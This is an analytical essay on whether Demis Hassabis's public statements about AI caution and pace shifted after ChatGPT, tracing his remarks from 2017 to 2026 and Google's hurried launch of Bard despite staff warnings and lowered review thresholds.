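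Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American essayist, had doubted that any of these arrangements would hold. Hassabis had spoken of pausing development shortly before AGI, and Branwen suspected that he was counting on the committee to enforce the pause. Branwen thought the committee was probably a rubber stamp, and predicted that Google would ignore it as soon as serious money was at stake. He compared the situation to that of WhatsApp, whose founders sold the messaging service to Facebook on the understanding that it would never carry advertising, but have since left and seen advertising introduced.

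### After Google fell behind

After Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, Branwen wrote that Hassabis's statements about Gemini had "taken on a capabilities tone". People who work on AI safety use "capabilities" for what a system can do, as distinct from whether anyone can control it. Branwen also saw no sign of the safety committee. He guessed that Google blamed Brain for letting others profit from its inventions, as Xerox had done with the personal computer, and that DeepMind had prevailed over Brain only by agreeing to concentrate on products.

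He admitted that he was "speculating wildly", but he was right about the products, since Hassabis's unit took over the Gemini chatbot in October 2024. His remark about tone is weaker evidence, because an executive announcing a new model will naturally talk about what it can do, and may do so without having changed his safety tests. But it does show that a close observer of DeepMind noticed a difference within months of ChatGPT's release, well before Hassabis began saying in interviews that he would have preferred a slower path.

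In April 2025, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised, though the question was about the military promise, not speed. Hassabis answered "No, I don't think so" and said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He also called it a "moral duty" for DeepMind to help with cyber defence and biosecurity.

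A principle that broad can justify almost anything. Hassabis could truthfully say he had kept it even though DeepMind refused all military work in 2014 and accepted some in 2025. He could defend any change of pace in the same way. The benefits of releasing a chatbot early might not have outweighed the risks in 2015, but perhaps they did in 2023, when millions of people were already using OpenAI's. His critics want to know what he would refuse to do under pressure, and they can't learn that from a principle of weighing benefits against risks.

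Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took up this criticism in July 2026. Hassabis had just published an essay proposing a standards body for frontier models, and Google had recently agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful purpose. Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal as an improvement, but warned that calling on others to act, with no consequences if they don't, could become "cheap talk". He held Hassabis partly responsible for the military contract, and blamed him more for maintaining that DeepMind's principles were intact. Mowshowitz wrote that the contract would have been forgivable if Sundar Pichai had overruled Hassabis, but that this would also have shown that Hassabis's strategy of influencing Google from the inside was failing.

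Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over the contract, said he had proposed a review body to oversee such work and, as a last resort, had written to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner said they did not act on the proposal before Google signed. He also pointed out that Hassabis had co-written the announcement that dropped the weapons ban from Google's AI principles, which is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed.

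The military case is not direct evidence about racing, but it resembles the charge about speed. Hassabis adopted a restriction when it required little sacrifice, Google came to find it a burden, the restriction was dropped, and he denied that his principles had changed. This makes it more plausible that he treated caution the same way, but only evidence about how Google built and released its models could establish that.

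### Where the accounts part

Hassabis and his critics agree on most of the events but disagree about whether his standard changed. He warned against cutting corners as early as 2017, at a conference at Asilomar, in California, and he would say that he believes the same today in worse circumstances. But if his rule was always to take as much care as the competition allows, he would have been patient while DeepMind led and moved faster once Google was behind, without ever changing his mind. His critics would reply that such a rule is no restraint, because it allows less care exactly when rivals appear. His statements before 2022 can help settle this only if he said what he would do when he was losing.

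It is also unclear how responsible Hassabis was for the launches. His formal authority grew in stages after April 2023, but it may not reflect how involved he was in practice. A former employee said that he was rarely seen in the part of the London office where people worked on Gemini, and called him "known but not seen", according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). That is one person's impression, from someone who plainly did not admire him. If it is accurate, Hassabis is less to blame for Gemini's launches, but it also weakens his reason for staying at Google, which is that he can influence how it builds AGI.

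Hassabis admits that he competed, but this does not show that the launches fell short of his standard, because a person can deplore a race and still compete carefully. To show that he also cut corners, his critics need to identify specific tests that Google shortened, promises it missed, or faults it knew about when it released a model.

The hardest disagreement is over whether Hassabis had a real alternative. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable, and his book mentions the view that rivalry with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition among American companies. The reviewer on LessWrong is unconvinced. He argues that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have managed to agree on nuclear weapons, and that Musk and Altman set off the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody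 could have prevented the race, but it doesn't establish what Hassabis alone could have done about it at Google in 2023.

Hassabis could have left. Jeff Dean, who had led Gemini's main technical projects, did so in 2026, and said that outside a public company "we might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). But by then Google had caught up. If Hassabis had resigned when Pichai offered him the merged unit, he would have avoided personal responsibility for the race and embarrassed the company, but Pichai would almost certainly have found someone else to build Gemini. Hassabis could also have taken the job on the condition that Google hold back any model his safety staff had not finished testing. Google needed him badly in April 2023, and he was unlikely to have as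 much bargaining power again.

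## Did his statements about pace change after ChatGPT?

If Hassabis was cautious only while DeepMind led, as his critics believe, his public statements should have changed once it fell behind. He has talked about the pace of AI since at least 2017, so we can compare what he said before and after ChatGPT. His remarks cover how people should build AI, what the competition is like, and how his own company is doing in it. He could change his mind about one of these and not the others, since a person may want stricter rules for a contest and still enjoy winning it. The comparison has to use the dates when he spoke, because one of his best-known warnings was published about two months after he gave it, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between.

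| Spoken | Published | Occasion | What he said | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2017 | 2017 | Panel at Asilomar, California | Developers should avoid a race that leads to corner-cutting, and might agree to spend years on verification | How to build AI; the competition |
| February to August 2018 | November 2018 | Interview for a book | AI is not a race with China; he is very confident that people can manage the risks | The competition; how to build AI |
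| Mid-2022 | 2022 | Lex Fridman's podcast | Language models are not ready for release at scale; he hopes DeepMind will be among the first to AGI | How to build AI; his company |
| November 2022 | 12 January 2023 | Magazine interview | Developers should not move fast and break things | How to build AI |
| January 2023 | 6 February 2023 | Newspaper interview at Davos | Chatbots' mistakes raise serious questions; Google's own may start as a beta | How to build AI; his company |
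| 2 May 2023 | 3 May 2023 | *Wall Street Journal* event | Progress may speed up; developers should proceed cautiously | How to build AI; the competition |
| 24 October 2023 | 25 October 2023 | Talk in Toronto | The motto again; AI development resembles the "wild west" | How to build AI; the competition |
| February 2025 | 14 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | The more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe | The competition |
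| By April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Magazine interview | Researchers should measure the risks and deal with them in advance | How to build AI |
| January 2026 | 21 January 2026 | Interview before Davos | It may be good that progress is not faster | How to build AI; the competition |
| January 2026 | January 2026 | Panel at Davos | He always expected Google to return to the top of the leaderboards | His company |
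| 14 July 2026 (written) | 14 July 2026 | Essay | Developers should share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch, and may need to slow down together | How to build AI; the competition |

### The standard he set at Asilomar

The earliest clear statement comes from a conference on the future of AI at Asilomar. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists Hassabis on a nine-person panel about superintelligence on 7 January 2017, alongside Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. When someone asked which challenge people should tackle immediately, Hassabis chose coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers start cutting corners. He said they would cut safety work because it doesn't improve a system's abilities and may even limit them slightly. He expected this to be a big problem worldwide, and a hard one where governments were involved.

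He also suggested, as a remedy, that the most capable developers could agree on safety procedures, or agree to verify their systems even if that took three years. "I think that would be a good thing," he said. The three years sound like an example he thought of on the spot. The wording comes from the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, a rough transcription with many typing errors, so individual words may be wrong, though the sense is clear.

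Bostrom, on the same panel, doubted that development could go slowly unless one project was far enough ahead for its developers to stop and think. According to Mallaby, Hassabis had similar hopes for a single project, but at Asilomar he talked about several developers reaching an agreement. He may have preferred an agreement and seen a single project as a fallback. He may also have seen little point in recommending a monopoly in front of Musk.

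The conference produced 23 principles for AI, including one on avoiding races: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." That summer, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about this principle for *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, called cutting corners on safety selfish, because the developer raises everyone's risk for private gain. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, agreed with the principle but thought it would be hard to police. Conn also quoted Musk's view that companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor who races will crush one who doesn't.

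The principle and Hassabis's Asilomar remarks both call for developers to act together, but they do not cover what a developer should do if the others refuse. A company could race after 2022 without contradicting either, provided it kept asking for an agreement and did not cut its safety work. The remarks therefore do not settle the critics' question of how Hassabis would behave under pressure.

### The date of the motto

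Hassabis's warning against moving fast and breaking things appeared in Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023) on 12 January. When the interviewer, Billy Perrigo, met Hassabis again in 2025, he dated their earlier conversation to November 2022, "just a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT". Most readers of the profile would conclude that Hassabis was reacting to ChatGPT, because it describes ChatGPT going viral in December 2022 and the criticism that followed, and a paragraph later says he had agreed to a rare interview "in this uncertain climate".

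Dating the remark to January 2023 instead of November 2022 is unfair to Hassabis, because a cynic could then dismiss it as a complaint about a rival that had just embarrassed Google. He had no such defeat to explain away in November 2022, when DeepMind's reputation was at its height. About four months earlier, the company had released predicted structures for nearly every known protein.

Other parts of the profile are harder to date. According to Time, DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of its own chatbot, Sparrow, some time in 2023, and was taking longer so that it could add features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," Hassabis said. Either Perrigo spoke to him again after ChatGPT came out, or Perrigo added the comparison himself. Hassabis may therefore have said this before or after the release, so the quotation is not reliable evidence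 of what he thought beforehand.

There seems to be no record of Hassabis using the motto before that November interview. His statements from the 2010s are about races and cut corners. He used it again on 24 October 2023, at a Toronto event held by a Canadian think tank and the Gairdner Foundation, which awards prizes for medical research. According to the Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023), he told the audience not to do "the typical Silicon Valley thing of moving fast and breaking things" and then repairing the damage. By then he had been running Google's combined AI unit for six months.

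### A formula he kept

In a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, Hassabis argued that people should approach AI with "the scientific method", forming hypotheses and running carefully controlled tests. He ruled out live A/B testing, in which a company tries different versions of a product on real users to see which does better. If something goes wrong with a game or a photo app, he said, the harm is small and the developer can soon fix it, but with a technology as powerful as AI, "it may cause a lot of harm before you can fix it". He also mentioned social media as a technology that people had already misused, a comparison he made again in 2025.

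After ChatGPT he repeated this almost word for word. On 2 May 2023, twelve days after the merger that put him in charge of catching up with OpenAI, he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that people should use AI in "a cautious manner using the scientific method", with "very careful controlled experiments" (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). He mentioned the scientific method again in Toronto. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that researchers must deal with the risks beforehand "rather than after the fact", because waiting "could be extremely risky" with technology this powerful.

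There is a hint of the same attitude in 2013. Alan Eustace, who led Google's scouting trip to DeepMind that year, told Time that Hassabis wanted to understand AI's effects on society before the technology was invented, rather than after it was deployed. Eustace was recalling a conversation from almost a decade earlier, and he had helped Google buy DeepMind. But OpenAI did not yet exist, so Hassabis had no rival to criticise.

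Hassabis's general standard therefore stayed the same for at least three years, and probably longer. He kept warning against haste even when his job was to help Google move faster and any shortcut Google took would have made him look hypocritical. Critics are wrong to say that he stopped urging caution when it became inconvenient.

The formula is also loose enough that he risked little by repeating it. Hardly anyone in the industry would oppose careful experiments, and OpenAI described its own safety work when it released ChatGPT. Hassabis's remarks at the *Wall Street Journal* event show how easily the standard could fit with haste. He said he saw no reason for progress to slow down and thought "it may even accelerate", and he gave no sign that this troubled him. According to Bove, he also assured the audience that DeepMind's work on AGI would not endanger civilisation soon, because its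 priority for the time being was to put AI into more products. This was an odd reassurance, because Google and OpenAI were competing to do exactly that.

### Trying AI out on the public

When Hassabis was more specific, his position did move. He told Fridman in 2022 that large language models were "not ready" for anyone to deploy at scale, because "we don't understand them well enough yet". He said researchers first needed better tools for analysing the models, better guard rails, and answers to ethical questions such as whether an AI system should always announce that it is one. He hedged a little, calling this his "current position" and saying he was very confident that the tools would arrive. Still, this was the closest he came before ChatGPT to a checkable rule, because he named a kind of product and a condition for releasing it.

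Some six months later he discussed a release in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023), an interview for the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* during the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2023. Fulterer told him that Google and DeepMind had held back their language models over safety concerns, that OpenAI had dared to go ahead, and that people were now calling Google's search engine obsolete. He answered that "a few serious questions" remained. He said that chatbots invent things, which doesn't matter for entertainment but does when somebody asks for medical advice. He also said that nobody can fully test a system that learns. Asked when the public could try Google's product, he said he couldn't tell her yet, but that "we can maybe start with a beta version", meaning an unfinished one that users help to test.

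In 2022 Hassabis's condition for releasing models widely was that researchers understood them first. In January 2023 he was asking how many mistakes people would tolerate in a particular use. He was plainly still uneasy, and the question is a sensible one for a consumer product, but it sets an easier condition, because a company can put a warning label on a chatbot it does not understand.

By 2026 he had gone further, telling Cleo Abram that a company cannot fully understand a system until millions of people have tried it. In 2022 his position was that wide release should wait until a system was understood, but he now saw wide release as one of the ways to understand it. This is the clearest change in what Hassabis has said about how to build AI, and it came after a competitor had shown that caution could be commercially disastrous.

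Hassabis has a good defence. He learned something unexpected about the public from ChatGPT's success, and a scientist who refused to change his view in response would also deserve criticism. He had told Fridman that his view was provisional, and the models he fears most are still to come.

The defence is weaker when applied to the reason he gave in 2022, that researchers did not understand the models. At Stanford in 2026 he said that progress was running ahead of understanding. Both statements can be true if researchers understand language models better than they did in 2022 but the models have improved faster still, which may well be the case. But he does not say in any of these later statements when researchers came to understand the models well enough.

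A decision from early 2022 suggests how his position might have changed. In its Chinchilla research, DeepMind had found that developers were training many of the industry's leading models inefficiently and could get more ability out of the same computing power. Hassabis told Time that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use the findings to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published, partly because "we weren't the only people to know".

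The reasoning is sound up to a point, because keeping a secret protects nobody if others already know it. But it makes the right amount of caution depend on what competitors can do. Someone who reasons this way will hold back a chatbot while nobody else has released one, and will see much less reason to do so afterwards. Hassabis could change course when ChatGPT appeared without abandoning a principle, because he and his colleagues had already weighed a decision in these terms. This is evidence that he was consistent, but it also supports the critics' complaint that the rule weakens exactly when rivals appear.

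### From three years to thirty days

Hassabis's proposals for slowing down have also changed. In July 2026 he published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers mounted. Developers would share each new model with the watchdog 30 days before launch, according to Semafor.

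Nine years earlier he had imagined the leading developers agreeing to three years of verification. That period and the essay's 30 days are not directly comparable, because the Asilomar panel was discussing superintelligence, which nobody had built, while the essay covers every frontier model, and developers release those several times a year. The 30 days would also come on top of any tests a company had already done itself.

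More importantly, the agreement he suggested in 2017 would have had developers wait until they had verified that their systems were safe, whereas the 2026 plan would let them go ahead unless an inspector found a major risk. The earlier arrangement might have caught a dangerous ability that a month of testing misses, but the later one would let it through. Governments and companies are far more likely to accept the later one, which is presumably why he proposed it. He was also much more definite in 2026, when he named an institution and a deadline, than in 2017, when he made a suggestion on a panel.

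His tone also became more urgent. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him calling the present a "precious window before AGI arrives". He sounded much calmer in 2018. When Ford (2018) asked him in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, whether people could manage the risks of advanced AI, he replied, "Yes, I'm very confident." He expected that within a decade most AI systems would no longer be black boxes, whose inner workings nobody can follow. Researchers would then learn how to control them and could turn what they learned into protocols for everyone. He also said that people should worry about these things, and that some of the long-term problems were so hard that researchers should start on them immediately.

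In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that keeping control of autonomous systems was "an extremely difficult challenge" and that he lay awake over the lack of cooperation between countries, companies and researchers. He had grown less reassuring about the dangers while his company was accelerating, when someone looking for excuses to go faster would more naturally have done the opposite. This suggests he was sincere, but it also makes his position harder to defend, because he was helping to speed up something that frightened him more than it had in 2018.

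### Whether it was a race

In a 2018 interview, Martin Ford asked Hassabis about the "perceived AI race with China" and whether an authoritarian government might gain an advantage. "I don't think it's a race in that sense," Hassabis replied. He said that researchers everywhere knew one another, collaborated and published openly, and he mentioned that the Chinese company Tencent had made its own copy of AlphaGo. He wanted any future rules to be international because he thought they would not work if some countries stayed out.

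In that line, Hassabis was talking about China, which Ford had asked him about, so it doesn't show how he saw OpenAI. Quoted today, it could make him look naive, or evasive about OpenAI, whose founders had been urging each other to catch up with DeepMind since 2015.

The reasons Hassabis gave in 2018 for denying that AI was a race later stopped being true. In a 2022 interview with Time, he was already complaining about "freeloaders" who read other people's research and contributed none, including some countries he declined to name, and he suggested that open publication might soon have to end. By January 2026 it had largely ended. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant companies could no longer share things so openly. He called this "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". He looked back fondly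 to a time when only a few dozen people were working on AI properly and most of them were good friends. If openness and friendship were what kept AI from being a race in 2018, then by his own test it had since become one.

His language about pace changed too. In Toronto he admitted that he missed the days when nobody talked about AI. He called the hype "a little bit out of control" and said the way the field was advancing looked "more like the wild west". His own unit was building Gemini at the time, and to his credit he said "we" when describing how people were advancing the frontier. In February 2025 he told Axios that racing made AI harder to keep safe. By June 2026 he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and wanted regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep up, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

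It was reasonable for his description of the competition to change, because the competition did become fiercer. His later remarks also don't contradict what he said at Asilomar, where he predicted roughly what happened.

Hassabis made the remark that seems to favour a slower pace most directly in his *Semafor* interview. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," he told Albergotti, adding that there was not much time to sort everything out before AGI. But they were discussing a shortage of memory chips and the decline in open research, which were holding the whole industry back. Hassabis had not chosen this obstacle, and Google was planning an unprecedented expansion of its data centres to overcome it. He may have been sincere, but a delay is easier to welcome when it affects all your competitors, and the remark is not evidence that he would have accepted one that affected only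 Google.

### How his own company was doing

Before ChatGPT, Hassabis seldom talked in public about DeepMind's rank, but he did talk about speed. He told Ford in 2018 that he had sold the company to Google because Google's computing power would let it carry out its mission "much more quickly". He said DeepMind had not needed the money, since his investors had been willing to keep funding it as an independent company.

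This fits badly with the slow, careful path to AGI that he described to Abram in 2026. In 2018, before ChatGPT and any commercial race, he gave speed as the reason for his most important business decision. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because AGI looked very distant in 2014 and he could have wanted to move quickly at first and slow down near the end. In 2022, he talked about a pause before AGI in *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. But his 2018 explanation means that the patience he describes was never a general preference for going slowly.

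He also wanted to be first, or close to it, so that he could help AGI turn out well. "I hope we're in the vanguard so we can influence how that goes," he told Fridman, explaining that the builders' culture and values would affect any AI system. Peter Molyneux, who gave him his first job in video games, told Time that Hassabis was "an incredibly competitive person" and had once beaten him 35 times in a row at a card game they had invented together.

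After ChatGPT, Hassabis began to talk about products and Google's competitive position. In May 2023 he predicted that Google's AI products would matter as much as the first iPhone, as Bove reported. On a panel at Davos in January 2026 with Dario Amodei of rival Anthropic, he said he had always been confident that Google would return to the top of the leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models. A few weeks later he said the story of Google as a sleeping giant was dead, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*.

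Leaderboards mostly rank models by how well they answer questions and carry out tasks. A company can top one without properly testing its model for dangerous abilities, so Hassabis's confidence at Davos is unrelated to the standard he set at Asilomar. He may still see leading as a way to influence how AGI goes, as he did in 2022, but that is much less obvious from the way he talks now.

He now expresses pride in Google's progress alongside continued worry about where it leads, sometimes in a single sentence. He made the remarks about leaderboards and about how slower might be better within about a week of each other. At Davos he also discussed systems that improve themselves without a human in the loop, which he said "we're all working on". He thought they could speed things up and that they carried risks. In the memo with which he left day-to-day management in August 2026, he told staff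 that AGI felt "close at hand" and that it was critical to "collectively get the next steps right", according to Axios.

### Edited answers and new questions

Some of this pattern may come from the way journalists work. Ford's publisher edited the transcripts for *Architects of Intelligence* and then let each interviewee revise and expand the text. Hassabis's remarks there about risk and China are therefore good evidence of his public position but poor evidence of what he might have said less guardedly. Perrigo condensed the 2025 interview. His earlier profile for Time is even further from a transcript, because he chose the quotations and wrote the text around them. The profile refers to "Hassabis's calls for the AI race to slow down", but those are Perrigo's words. In the quotations Perrigo printed, Hassabis asks for care, which is compatible with going fairly fast.

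The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* interview is the least reliable source for exact wording. The English version is a machine translation from German, in which language models become "speech AI", and Hassabis very probably gave his answers in English. The interview is still some evidence of what he thought, since he discusses a beta version and the problem of mistakes at some length, but a single phrase from it isn't reliable evidence. Fridman's podcast is the best of these sources for Hassabis's own wording because it runs for about two hours and he has time to finish his thoughts, although the transcript contains errors, even in Fridman's name.

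Interviewers' questions changed more than the editing did. In 2018 Ford asked every interviewee about jobs, the path to AGI and the risks, and had no reason to ask which company was winning. After ChatGPT, interviewers asked mostly about that. The headline of Patel's interview for The Verge, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, included the phrase "plans to stay competitive". At Davos in 2026 the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, brought up the change in "the pecking order of the race" before Hassabis mentioned leaderboards. Fortune (2026) introduced him that February as "still the one to beat". An executive who answers such questions will sound more competitive than he did in 2018, even if he hasn't changed.

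So the growth in competitive talk is weaker evidence of a change in Hassabis than it looks. The change in what he said about releasing models is better evidence because the subject stayed the same. Fridman interviewed him before ChatGPT and Fulterer after it. Both discussed with him whether language models were fit for public use, and he gave them different answers.

Hassabis and his critics would disagree over whether he would hold back a finished model while a rival released a similar one. Fulterer came close to asking this in January 2023, when she asked whether he was now under pressure to respond to ChatGPT quickly. He talked about the mistakes chatbots make, and neither admitted nor denied that he was under pressure.

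## How Bard was launched and what part Hassabis had in it

Fulterer's interview came out on 6 February 2023, the day Google announced Bard. Hassabis had talked to her in January about "our product". He may not have meant Bard, although anyone who saw both pieces of news that day could easily have assumed he did. Google and DeepMind had each built a chatbot, and neither had been freely available to the public.

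### The chatbots Google kept back

Google had chatbot technology long before it had a chatbot product. By the end of 2020 it had Meena, a chatbot that could hold a credible conversation, according to The Decoder, and it unveiled LaMDA the following year. Even Google's own engineers could find its best models hard to access. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), reprinted by Insurance Journal, reports a former employee saying they often tried out ideas on other companies' systems first, then looked for a way to do the same within Google's bureaucracy. The article remains the most detailed account of how staff saw the launch.

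DeepMind's chatbot was Sparrow. EMARKETER's *Google’s DeepMind might release ChatGPT competitor Sparrow this year* says DeepMind postponed its release in September 2022 over concerns about public safety, but there seems to be no other evidence that a release had been planned. The private test that Hassabis mentioned to Time, which The Independent and others also reported, would have given a limited group access to Sparrow. Sparrow never became a public product.

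Google's executives explained their caution at a staff meeting in December 2022, after employees asked whether LaMDA had been a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, then head of AI, replied that the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because it ran much more "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* relays this from CNBC, and Gizmodo reports that Sundar Pichai gave the same reason.

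Hassabis said the delay was "about being responsible" and not a question of fear. Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), published on 2 March, reports this as his reply to some people's suspicion that Google had waited because a chatbot would undermine its search engine.

Protecting users and protecting a company's reputation usually require the same decisions, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms both the patient and the company. Once a competitor has released a chatbot, the two aims can require different decisions. LaMDA's invented answers were about as dangerous to users in January 2023 as in November 2022, but Google now had far more to lose by waiting. If Google had held LaMDA back mainly to protect its users, ChatGPT's success should have changed its plans only modestly. It might have changed them somewhat, since millions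 of people were learning from ChatGPT that chatbots make things up. But Google changed course within weeks, which suggests that Dean's explanation was closer to the truth than Hassabis's, at least for LaMDA. The decision about Sparrow was separate, and Hassabis may have been describing his own motives accurately.

### A hundred days

By 22 December 2022 Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, according to a New York Times report summarised in Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022). Nobody has established who declared it. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase himself, but he did not deny that it had happened (Fortune, 2023). He moved some teams onto AI products and held meetings in December about AI strategy. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, and they met executives to discuss the strategy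 (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*). These reports attribute the decisions to Pichai and unnamed managers, not to Hassabis.

Google then gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to WIRED's 2025 reconstruction, which drew on more than 50 current and former employees and which Quartz summarises. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, so if the team met its deadline exactly, the 100 days began on 11 December, around the time Dean was telling staff how conservatively Google was moving. At that meeting, CNBC reported, he and Pichai also hinted that a launch might be coming, so Dean was not necessarily misleading anyone.

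Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president who later ran the Gemini app, told WIRED that the company had wanted "quality over speed, but fast". In practice, the company seems to have put speed first. Managers told staff to work at "Bard speed", meaning much faster than usual, according to Victor in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*. Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)* records that in January employees were intensively testing a prototype called "Apprentice Bard" along with other chatbots.

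Pichai (2023) announced Bard on 6 February in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Selected outsiders, whom he called "trusted testers", could use it immediately, and the public would get access "in the coming weeks". The date was probably deliberate, since Microsoft planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT's technology the next day. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* says that Google "rushed" the launch.

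Bard first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Pichai explained that this version needed less computing power, so Google could offer Bard to more people and get more feedback. This was close to OpenAI's argument for releasing ChatGPT, an argument Google had resisted about two months earlier.

The announcement included a short animation in which Bard suggested discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope that a parent could explain to a nine-year-old. Bard said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but astronomers had taken one with another telescope in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell sharply on 8 February, and the usual figure for the loss in market value is about $100 billion. Fortune (2023) attributed the fall to the factual errors in the demonstration, but Microsoft had shown off the new Bing the day before, and investors may have been reacting to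 that as well.

Hsiao called it "an innocent mistake", and no doubt it was. But Google chose the example itself, for its most important announcement in years, and could have checked the claim in minutes. The episode is good evidence of haste but not evidence about safety, because a wrong answer about a telescope hurts nobody, and the $100 billion fall in Google's market value reflected investors' view of its prospects, not how carefully it had tested Bard.

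### "Please do not launch"

In the six weeks between Bard's announcement and its public opening, Google's own staff were telling the company what was wrong with it. When employees asked Bard how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would have led to a crash. One wrote that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". Another called it "a pathological liar". In February someone posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

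Bloomberg took these remarks from screenshots and internal documents, so there is little reason to doubt them, but they came from people Google had asked to find faults. Any chatbot of the time would have drawn similar remarks, and some employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors. The objections show that Google knew about serious faults before it released Bard, but not that the faults were unusual.

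Google's willingness to lower its own standards is more damaging. The company scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, which was responsible for upholding the company's AI principles. She told the group that compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Products would still have to score 100 per cent on child safety. On "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, rather than 99 per cent.

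Gennai was proposing to lower a specific standard, and she gave the reason. Bloomberg did not report what Bard eventually scored or whether earlier products had to reach 99 per cent, so she may only have been admitting what Google already did. Fairness problems also differ from the dangers Hassabis usually talks about. But a company that lowers one threshold because a competitor is ahead gives outsiders reason to ask about its others.

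In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard might do harm and that Google should not release it yet. Bloomberg's sources said Gennai overruled them. But Gennai said she added further risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead. They approved "a limited experimental launch", with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

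In the statement Bloomberg printed, Gennai did not deny that her reviewers had judged Bard unready, and in both versions Google released it anyway. The versions differ over who made the decision. Hers is more plausible, because the head of one review group could hardly have launched the company's answer to ChatGPT by herself. If she is right, Google's leaders approved the launch after reading the warnings, which is arguably worse for the company than a single official dismissing them. Google has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the guardrails addressed the harms it described.

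In its defence, Google could say that it opened Bard gradually, starting with a waiting list in the United States and Britain, and called it an "experiment". Opening gradually was a real precaution, because Google could find faults while relatively few people were exposed to them. The label is harder to judge. Google was truthfully telling users that Bard was unfinished, but employees said its leaders had chosen the word because the public might forgive an experiment's shortcomings. The label would also have done little to protect anyone who followed Bard's advice on scuba diving, although Bloomberg did not report that anyone had been harmed.

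A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in its responsible AI teams. One of those teams had lost at least three members in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programmes. Staff responsible for the ethics and safety of new products told Bloomberg that Google had warned them not to get in the way of its generative AI tools. Two employees added that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside the cloud business and a few sensitive areas such as biometrics and children, which would mean that reviewers could advise against a launch but not stop it.

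Some of Bloomberg's 18 sources had reasons to think badly of Google. More than a dozen of them said the company reached a turning point when it pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, in 2020 and 2021. This may have biased what they said about the mood inside the company, but it doesn't affect Gennai's remarks about fairness or her own account of how Google approved the launch.

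Jacob Devlin, a Google researcher who left for OpenAI, said that people at Google Brain had trained Bard on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. Analytics India Magazine reported that he objected because this broke OpenAI's rules. Google denied the allegation. If Devlin was right, it was another sign that Google was hurrying, but the people he accused worked for Brain, not DeepMind.

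### What DeepMind contributed

There is little evidence that DeepMind contributed to Bard. In his announcement, Pichai credited DeepMind and Google AI with "advancing the state of the art" in general, but he named only LaMDA, a Google model rather than a DeepMind one, as the basis for Bard. Dean led Google's AI and research work until April, Fortune (2023) reported. DeepMind's researchers may have given advice or shared code, but nobody seems to have documented it.

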